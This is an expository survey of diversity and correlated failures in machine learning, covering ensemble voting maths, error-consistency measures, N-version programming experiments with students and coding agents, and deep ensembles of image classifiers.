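# Diversity of solutions and failure modes in machine learning systems

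## What counts as a different solution or a different failure, and how it is measured

In machine learning, diversity is variation among systems that do the same job. For example, two image classifiers may have learned from different photographs, two language models may come from different companies, or two networks may differ only in the random numbers that training began with. Engineers care about diversity because combining systems that fail on different inputs removes some mistakes, and comparing them exposes others. Neither method works when the systems fail on the same inputs, however different they look from outside. Most research on the subject is about which differences between systems lead to different failures.

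A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, called the loss. One complete execution of this procedure is a training run. The randomness in a run comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a single number, the random seed, determines both. Changing the seed therefore gives a different network even when the data, code and settings stay the same.

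An ensemble is a set of models, called members, and a rule for combining their outputs into one answer. For numerical outputs, the usual rule is the mean. For labels, it is often a majority vote, the answer that more than half of the members give. Ensembles are older than deep learning. In bagging, each member trains on a different random resample of the data. In boosting, members train one after another, with more weight on the examples that earlier members got wrong. With neural networks, people often do neither and only change the random seed. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) cites the textbook view that random starting weights are often enough to make the members' errors partly independent. The degree of independence has to be measured by experiment.

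### Weights, methods, answers and errors

Two networks can differ in their weights, in the method they use internally, in the answers they give, and in the inputs they get wrong. A difference in one of these does not imply a difference in the next.

Different weights are the weakest evidence that two networks have learned different solutions. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A single layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, so a difference in weights between two runs shows almost nothing about what the networks do.

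Different methods can produce identical outputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of two sorting programs. Quicksort splits a list into elements smaller and larger than a chosen one and repeats on each part, while Mergesort sorts the two halves separately and then merges them. Both produce the same sorted list. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that language models can also reach identical outputs through distinct internal paths. To study methods directly, researchers compare representations, the patterns of internal activity by which networks encode their inputs, but this requires access to the inside of the model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, prefer to compare inputs and outputs, partly because this also works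 for commercial models whose weights outsiders cannot inspect.

Two systems can give different answers on every item and never be wrong, since a maze may have two shortest routes and a programming exercise may have dozens of correct solutions. Each distinct correct solution, or correct method, is a solution mode. If one model names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another names Melbourne, their answers differ but both are wrong. An input that two or more systems all get wrong is a shared failure, whether or not they gave the same answer.

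If two networks fail on different inputs, their answers must differ somewhere, so they compute different functions and have different weights. Studies of protection against failure therefore start with errors and treat other differences between the networks as possible explanations for them.

### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three models, each wrong on 10% of inputs, vote on questions with two possible answers. The majority is wrong exactly when at least two of the models are. If the models fail independently, the probability that a given pair fails while the third model is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, which makes 0.027, and all three models fail together with probability 0.001, so the vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the models are copies of one another, the vote is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single model.

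Real systems fall in between, partly because some inputs are hard for every system, even those built independently. A simple way to represent this is a common shock, in which all models fail together on some fraction of inputs and fail independently on the rest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this approach for language models. If the common fraction is 5% and each model's total error stays at 10%, each model must fail on 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.26%, of the remaining inputs. A majority vote of three models gets 0.80% of those inputs wrong, for a total error of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0080, or about 5.8%. Voting therefore removes 4.2 percentage points of error, compared with 7.2 if all failures were independent.

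Adding members makes the contrast sharper.

| Number of models, each with 10% error | Vote error, independent failures | Vote error, all fail together on 5% of inputs | Vote error, identical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 10% |

The column for independent failures illustrates the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as more voters are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) identifies this theorem as the intuition behind panels of language models. With a common shock, the error stops falling at 5%. No voting rule could lower it further, because no member gives the right answer on the inputs the shock affects. More generally, Chen states that if all members fail together on a fraction β of inputs, no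 scheme that outputs one of their answers can have accuracy above 1 − β. This limit applies to weighted votes and to routers, which choose a model for each question.

For two models the arithmetic has a compact form. Let p₁ and p₂ be the error rates and r the correlation between the two models' errors, counting each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Then

joint error rate = p₁p₂ + r √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ).

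The product p₁p₂ is the rate of shared failures expected if the models fail independently, and the other term is the excess over that rate. Gorbett and colleagues, who use the formula for pairs of models that judge false claims, give an example with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent models would fail together on 0.5% of inputs. In the worst case, the less accurate model repeats every error of the better one, and they fail together on 5%. The rate of shared failures can therefore differ tenfold between independence and the worst case at the same accuracies, and a table of accuracies doesn't show where in that range a pair lies.

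In this formula, the rate of shared failures depends on the models' error rates as well as their error correlation, so lower correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared failures. Two models with 5% error each and a correlation of 0.5 fail together on about 2.6% of inputs, while two models with 20% error each and no correlation fail together on 4%. Replacing a good second model with a worse but "more diverse" one can therefore increase shared failures.

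### The effective number of models

Another way to express dependence is to ask how many independent models a group of correlated ones is worth. Write each vote as 1 for yes and 0 for no, let p be the chance of a yes, and let r be the correlation between any two votes. One vote has variance p(1 − p). The sum of N votes has N of these variances, plus N(N − 1) covariances of size r p(1 − p), one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

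p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)r) / N.

An average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of models,

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

With r = 0, all N votes count in full, and with r = 1, they count as one. For values of r in between, the effective number of votes rises towards a limit of 1/r as N grows. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models count as just under two independent votes.

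Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, gave five language models, all small enough to run locally, the name, description and dependencies of some 65,000 Linux software packages and asked whether each package was relevant to cryptography. All five returned a usable answer for 63,529 packages. On average, the models answered yes about 8% of the time. If their answers had been independent, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378, but the actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. The five models were therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (5 divided by 3.1), which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52. At that correlation, adding more models of the same sort would never make the group equivalent to much more than 1.9 independent models, which Hirsch and colleagues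 round to 2.

The effective number of 1.6 is calculated from the correlation between votes, though, and votes also coincide when every model is right. Five perfect classifiers would have a correlation of 1, and so an effective number of 1, without making any mistakes. Many Linux packages plainly have nothing to do with cryptography, so some of the agreement comes from all five models getting easy cases right. The study checked the answers against human labels on 390 packages, chosen in equal numbers from each level of agreement, which overrepresents contested cases. On these packages, the vote was right 73% of the time and the best single model 76%. After the researchers improved the prompts and the handling of malformed answers, both scored 85%.

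To measure protection, it makes more sense to apply the formula to errors. Kohli did this with nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns.

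Even when it is computed from errors, the effective number describes the precision of an average and does not by itself give the error of a majority vote. The three models with the 5% common shock have errors with a pairwise correlation of about 0.47, so their effective number is about 1.5, and their vote is wrong on 5.8% of inputs. Suppose instead that exactly two models fail on 14.2% of inputs, each pair equally often, all three fail on 0.5%, and no model ever fails alone. Each model still has 10% error, and the pairwise correlation and effective number are still about 0.47 and 1.5. But the vote is now wrong on 14.7% of inputs, which is worse than any single model. Chen gives the general result that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail at once, so joint failures have to be counted directly.

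### Spread and error when the outputs are numbers

When members predict a number and the ensemble reports their mean, there is an exact relation between disagreement and error. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied the disagreement term under the name of ambiguity, and the relation is now known as the ambiguity decomposition. For squared error, on any single input,

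ensemble error = average member error − spread,

where the spread is the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. Suppose that the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Their mean is 10.5, and each prediction lies 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 6.25. The ensemble's error is 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which is indeed the square of 0.5.

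A member's error is its difference from the ensemble mean plus the mean's difference from the target. When these errors are squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The members' average squared error therefore equals the ensemble's squared error plus the spread of the members' predictions. Since the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than the members' average. It can easily be higher than the best member's, though. If the target is 10 and two members predict 10 and 13, the ensemble predicts 11.5, while the first member has no error.

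If two members instead predict 12 and 13 for the same target of 10, their squared errors are again 4 and 9, so individually they are as good as the members that predicted 8 and 13. But both predictions are too high, so the spread is only 0.25 and the ensemble's error is 6.25. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions but does not remove an error that the members share. Krogh and Vedelsby valued the spread because it can be computed on unlabelled data, but a small spread can occur both when all the members are right and when they are all wrong by the same amount.

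Wood and colleagues extended the relation in two directions. The ambiguity decomposition holds for one particular set of trained models. Their theorem averages over the chance in training as well, and so connects ensembles with the standard analysis of a single model's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the central prediction that a training procedure would give over many runs, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that centre. For an ensemble the theorem reads

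expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where noise is the part of the loss that no model could avoid and diversity is the expected spread of the members around their combined prediction. The other extension is to losses beyond squared error, among them cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities, and the Poisson loss for counts. There is a condition: the rule for combining members has to match the loss. For squared error it is the ordinary mean. For cross-entropy it is a normalised geometric mean of the members' probabilities.

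The minus sign in front of diversity means only that more diversity lowers the loss if bias and variance stay fixed, which they rarely do in practice. Maximising diversity, as many people have been tempted to do, can therefore fail to improve the ensemble. If the two models from the first example predict 4 and 17 instead of 8 and 13, the spread rises from 6.25 to 42.25, but the average member error rises by the same amount, from 6.5 to 42.5, and the ensemble still predicts 10.5. Wood and colleagues found a milder version of this when they used bagging to train neural networks on images of handwritten digits. An ensemble of networks with 20 hidden units had clearly higher diversity than an ensemble of networks with 100, but it did worse because the larger networks had lower bias and lower variance. The favourable case is to add members without changing them. When the same researchers added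 decision trees of one fixed depth to an ensemble that predicted house prices, average bias and variance stayed level, and the increase in diversity accounted for the whole improvement. Even then the benefit is limited, because members that all come from one training procedure have the same bias, and their diversity can at most cancel their variance.

The theorem does not cover majority votes. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, Wood and colleagues prove that no measure of disagreement that ignores the correct label can account for the difference in error between the ensemble and its average member. Suppose that two members of an ensemble predict yes and a third predicts no. If yes is correct, the vote has an error of 0 and the average member an error of 1/3, so the ensemble does better than its average member. If no is correct, the vote has an error of 1 and the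 average member 2/3, so the ensemble does worse. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so the correct labels are needed to tell whether it helps the vote.

### Error consistency and error agreement

Two scores for comparing the errors of a pair of models recur throughout the experimental literature. Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with one another and with people. Both participants see the same inputs, and each response counts only as right or wrong. The observed overlap is the share of inputs on which the two are both right or both wrong. Some overlap is bound to arise by chance, and more of it when both are accurate, so the score subtracts the overlap that independent participants with accuracies a₁ and a₂ would have:

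expected overlap = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

Two models with 90% accuracy have an expected overlap of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the observed overlap is 0.91, error consistency is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. On 1,000 inputs, each model makes 100 errors, and the two share 55 of them, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. Even with an overlap of 0.91, each model makes 45 errors that the other does not.

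A score of 0 means chance-level overlap, and 1 means that the two models fail on exactly the same inputs. The rest of the scale depends on accuracy. Two models with 90% accuracy that never fail together score only −0.11, because by chance they would fail together on only 1% of inputs. If one model has 10% error and the other 5%, the score cannot exceed about 0.64, even if the less accurate model makes every error the other makes. The score is also noisy when there are few failures. Some of the tests that Geirhos and colleagues analysed had 160 images, on which two independent models with 90% accuracy would share one or two errors. For this reason, they compared participants mostly on altered pictures, such as outlines and silhouettes, that made both people and networks fail often enough to measure the overlap.

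They note that a high score does not prove that two systems use the same strategy. Making errors on the same inputs is necessary for that but not sufficient, as the two sorting programs illustrate.

Goel and colleagues describe two further gaps in error consistency. It treats any two wrong answers as agreement, so the models that chose Sydney and Melbourne would count as alike. It also ignores confidence. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is nearly the same as one that gives them 51% and 49%, yet one counts as right and the other as wrong. They designed a measure called CAPA to fill both gaps.

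*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures error agreement, which is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It excludes other questions because two accurate models agree on most questions merely by being right. The chance level depends on the number of options. With four options, three are wrong, so two models that picked among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. On a question set with three to ten options per question, mostly ten, the chance level was 0.127. With two options, error agreement is always 100% and therefore carries no information.

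The chance figure assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. When a question has one plausible distractor, unrelated models, and people too, tend to make the same mistake. Error agreement above chance is therefore evidence that two models favor the same wrong answers, but it does not show that they share an origin or method.

Error agreement does not measure how often both models fail. Suppose the models in one pair are both wrong on 10 questions out of 1,000 and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them. The models in another pair are both wrong on 200 and give the same wrong answer on 100. Error agreement is 90% for the first pair and 50% for the second, but someone who accepts any answer that both models give would accept 9 false answers from the first pair and 100 from the second.

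## Programs written independently by people and by language models

Engineers ran into shared failures in ordinary software before they studied them in machine learning. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978, several teams work from the same specification of what a program must do, and each writes its own version without talking to the others. All the versions then run on every input, and a voter passes on the output that most of them give. The idea comes from hardware, where identical parts running side by side protect against one of them wearing out. Identical copies of a program would all contain the same mistakes, so N-version programming relies on different people making different ones.

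Multi-version programming was in use by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention the Airbus A310, which had two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs stayed too far apart. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever two control programs disagreed. Advocates also hoped to save money, reasoning that if versions fail independently, each can be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and testers can accept an output as correct when two versions agree on it. One suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. These arguments assumed independent failures, but nobody had yet run an experiment to test that assumption.

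### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It received up to 100 radar points and checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results according to further inputs to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 random tests. Each program faced a different set of tests, so that no single set could filter the same fault out of all of them.

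The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. The researchers estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about twenty years of operation.

The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that revisits the experiment, gives 127 as the number of such inputs expected if the versions failed independently. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. Two of the inputs each caused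 eight versions to fail.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the failures were independent, we would expect the two programs to share less than one. The programmers worked on opposite sides of the United States, so copying is unlikely to explain the overlap.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one, four programmers compared the cosines of angles where the specification required comparing the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent with exact numbers, but computers round, so the results differed in borderline cases. Another fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer handled only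 one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the surrounding algorithms differed, but all 37 inputs that failed in the second version also failed in the first.

Some faults that appeared in only one program were much cruder. One programmer typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch most such slips, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared misconceptions. They also suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

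### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. They attributed it to a casual programming process, student programmers, too little testing and a problem too small to allow real diversity. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting their results.

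Knight and Leveson's reply to the claim of different results is convincing. The main UCLA experiment counted identical faults in six versions of a program and found few. But a vote compares outputs, and faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Counting identical faults therefore does not test whether failures are independent, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the UCLA group had tested this. A NASA project with four universities did test it. Its researchers, including Kelly, ran 20 versions of a different program on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

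The 27 programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates, which weakens the objection about quality. The 200 tests were only an entry check, and the students had already tested their own programs. As for the size of the problem, Knight and Leveson point out that UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers fewer choices, while their own was short because it stated only what the program had to do. Both sides used students, so neither could conclude much about professionals. However, one Irvine programmer, whose program shared failures with that of a Virginia student with no professional experience, had more than ten years of it.

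Joseph also argued that only identical wrong outputs are dangerous, because if two versions are wrong in different ways, the voter can detect the disagreement and raise an alarm. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it should. Which of them is right depends on the application. A railway can stop its trains when programs disagree, but an aircraft in flight has to keep working. The distinction mattered little in this experiment, because the results were identical when the researchers repeated the vote separately for each output value, as critics had suggested.

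Voting reduced failures a great deal, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. The reply gives an average of about 700 failures per million inputs for single versions and 40 for three versions with a majority vote. Based on the failure counts of the individual versions, independence would have brought the second figure down to about one. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to any particular set.

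### Why independent work does not give independent failures

Before Knight and Leveson published their results, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that we should not expect programs to fail independently, even when their programmers work in complete isolation.

Programmers could write many different programs for a given specification, each with some probability of being the one they produce. The difficulty of an input x, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn from this population fails on x. A random program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty over the inputs that occur in use.

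Now draw two programs independently. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so for any fixed input the failures are independent. To get the probability that both fail on a random input, we have to average this square over all inputs, which gives

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the rate of shared failures expected if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is positive unless practically every input is equally hard. So when difficulty varies, two independently written programs fail together more often than independent failures would.

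Suppose that two independently written programs each fail half the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together at a rate of 0.005² = 0.000025. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, 100 times as high. When the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the probability that the second fails rises from 0.5% to 50%. This can happen without any copying or shared training or habits, as long as the programmers find the same inputs hard.

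For a vote among three versions, the probability of failure on an input of difficulty θ is 3θ²(1 − θ) + θ³. At θ = 0.5 this is 0.5, so in the example above a majority vote of three is no more reliable than a single version. At θ = 0.6 it is 0.648, and the vote does worse than one program. Adding versions makes the vote more reliable on inputs where fewer than half of programs fail and less reliable where more than half do. Eckhardt and Lee also calculated a milder case, in which no program fails on about 99% of inputs and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. Single versions then fail on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote of five would bring this rate below one in a billion, but under their model it takes seventeen versions.

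The common shock from the voting arithmetic is a special case in which θ is 1 on some inputs and constant on the rest. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the general version is hard to apply in practice, because measuring θ(x) would require commissioning many independent programs for the same job. The result also describes averages over the population, so a particular pair of programs may happen to fail on entirely different inputs.

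Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must work in different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method, A or B, now has its own difficulty function, and one program from each fails together at the rate

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The formula has a covariance in place of a variance, and a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

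This is a demanding condition. Suppose that each of two methods produces programs that fail half the time on that method's hardest 1% of inputs and never elsewhere. If the two sets of hard inputs do not overlap, the programs never fail together. If the sets share a hundredth of their inputs, as expected by chance, the programs fail together as often as if their failures were independent. If the sets share a tenth, joint failures are ten times as frequent. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, considers a negative covariance unlikely in practice, but notes that using two methods should still help, because the worst case is that exactly the same inputs are hard for both. His claim holds "all other things being equal", so it does not cover a second method whose programs are much worse. For two-out-of-three voting, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule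 for choosing methods that did not rely on conditions nobody can check in practice.

### Coding agents write the launch interceptor program

Each student in the 1986 experiment spent nearly 50 hours on the program on average. Language models produce a version for very little money, which removes the main practical objection to N-version programming and makes the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models with software that lets them write, run and correct programs on their own. They tested 23 models, spread over five agent systems, in three programming languages each. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test of 200 cases.

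Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed and the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. The excess is smaller than among the students' programs, but the shared failures are more concentrated. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both versions failed at least once, in 81 the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent system did not prevent these identical failures either.

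Most of the failures came from testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That is often the smallest circle containing them, but if the triangle has an obtuse angle, the circle with the longest side as its diameter is smaller and also contains all three. Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is plausible for some angle comparisons, where the text allowed two formulations that differ after rounding. It is less plausible for the circles, because whether three points fit inside a given circle has only one correct answer. The agents seem to have shared a misconception here, much like the students who forgot a case on the straight line.

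Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible sets of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for the sets, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. They call this strong evidence that the method is useful. But the improvement was smaller than among the students' programs, where the average fell from about 700 to 40, and if the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below one. Voting dealt well with unusual faults, since no set failed on more than 419 inputs, but it could not help when two of the three versions drew the wrong circle.

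### Twelve models and 224 problems

One task with one difficult piece of geometry is not enough to measure how much each source of variety contributes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) and three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs per problem for every combination of language and prompt, for a total of 900 programs per problem.

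The problems came from a collection of 1,651, excluding short problems and those that nearly all earlier programs had solved or failed. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about twenty for edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. As in the older experiments, programs first had to pass a basic check, which here consisted of three simple tests. About 41% of the programs failed this check.

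To compare two programs, the researchers count the tests that both fail and subtract the number expected by chance. If the programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected overlap is FᵢFⱼ / T. The co-failure score Z divides the excess by its standard deviation:

Z = (shared failures − FᵢFⱼ / T) / √( FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)) ).

If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Z is about 1.6 if they share two failures and 3 if they share all three. As with error consistency, zero means chance-level overlap and a negative score means less overlap than chance.

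On the ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, the average rose to 3.39, partly because the score's upper limit, √(T − 1), increases with the number of tests, T. The share of pairs with significant overlap rose only to 72%.

A positive average was to be expected because the chance level assumes that all tests are equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, unrelated human programmers would also score above zero on tests of varying difficulty. Comparing pairs that share a model, language or prompt with pairs that do not is more informative, because both kinds of pair face the same problems. Using different models lowered the average score by 0.36 on ordinary tests and by 0.78 on edge cases. Using different languages made a moderate difference, and using different prompts made almost none (0.03).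 Even asking for unconventional solutions had little effect on how similar the programs' code was.

The second measure, redundancy effectiveness, expresses how much of the possible benefit a vote achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members).

Reliability is the share of cases in which a program, or a vote among programs, passes every test for a problem. Single programs averaged 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five, which is 43% and 44% of the gain expected if programs failed independently. With five programs, independent failures would have raised reliability to about 0.95.

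| Versions in the vote | Share of possible gain, three versions | Share of possible gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two strategies | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model is clearly the most useful step, and with three versions it helped for all twelve models. Five versions from a single model still had a higher absolute reliability (0.94) than mixed sets (0.91). Nogueira and colleagues attribute this to the entry check, which strong models pass more often. Strong models therefore supply more of the single-model sets, so those sets contain better programs to begin with.

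The gain from voting depends heavily on which models write the versions. The pair with the least correlated failures, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible gain with five versions. For one pair of weak models the figure was negative, meaning the vote did worse than the average version, which can happen when most versions fail on the same inputs. No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the strongest pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Someone who already knows which model is best would therefore do better to use it alone, at least on problems like these.

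The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs, from fifteen problems, to find out why they failed. On some problems, the programs visibly failed for the same reason. In one, many programs counted with a loop although a direct formula existed, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. On other problems, the failures looked different but had a common cause. One task was to determine how values on a grid were connected. The 34 partly correct programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, yet most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, when the answer depended on the layout. Different failure patterns still help a vote, whatever their cause, because the vote only needs a majority to be right on each test. But they are poor evidence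 that the models approached the problem in different ways.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors on multiple-choice questions, but in this study stronger models' failures were more distinct. The manual analysis suggests that this is because weak models share simple errors, such as the slow loop, that strong ones avoid. Programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

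The twelve models were small, mid-sized or older systems, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. The problems date from 2021, and some models may have seen solutions in training. Nogueira and colleagues argue that this cannot account for the shared failures, because a memorised correct solution would pass the tests. They also regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because their precise specifications leave little room for shared misunderstandings. The best-case claim is only partly convincing, because a short problem with one standard solution also leaves little room for different designs, which was the UCLA group's complaint about the launch interceptor program. Larger software might allow more varied designs as well as more misunderstandings.

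## Image classifiers trained from different random seeds and by different methods

Retraining a neural network from a new random seed is the nearest equivalent to hiring another programmer. This takes little computing for image classifiers, networks that take a picture and assign a probability to each label on a fixed list, and researchers have done it hundreds of thousands of times. They mostly use two collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small pictures for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used networks much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures describe an earlier generation of networks.

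Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed the deep ensemble in 2017. An engineer trains the same network several times on the same data, each time from different random starting weights, and averages the probabilities the copies give each label. The idea came from bagging, which trains each model on a different resample of the data, but *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) reports that resampling is unnecessary in practice and can make the ensemble worse.

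Combining several networks into an ensemble improves accuracy modestly. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of ResNet20, a small network. On CIFAR-10, a single copy classified 93.0% of the test pictures correctly on average, and the ensemble 94.4%. Accuracy rose from 73.4% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 55.4% to 62.9% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On all three datasets, the ensemble made between 17% and 20% fewer errors than a single network. The CIFAR-10 ensemble was wrong on 5.6% of pictures, whereas a majority vote among five networks with 7% error would be wrong on about 0.3% if the networks failed independently.

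### Fresh starts and loss basins

Researchers often explain the variety in a deep ensemble by picturing training as a walk through a landscape, where each location is one setting of all the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves downhill to a solution, and the region of low loss around that solution is called a loss basin. Two networks lie in the same basin if mixing their weights in any proportion, such as half and half, doesn't reduce accuracy. Separately trained networks fail this test. When Lion and colleagues mixed the weights of their five CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy fell by 72 percentage points on average, although averaging the same networks' outputs raised it.

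Fort and colleagues proposed that deep ensembles work because networks trained from different random starts end in different basins, where they compute different functions. They suggested that methods that need less compute stay in a single basin because they make many variants of one trained network. To test this, they saved versions of a network during one training run and measured how often pairs of versions labeled the same test picture differently. These versions mostly agreed, while networks trained from separate starts disagreed far more often. The researchers also made variants of a finished network in four ways, including shifting its weights in random directions and switching off some of its units at random. Some variants had weights far from the original's but still made similar predictions.

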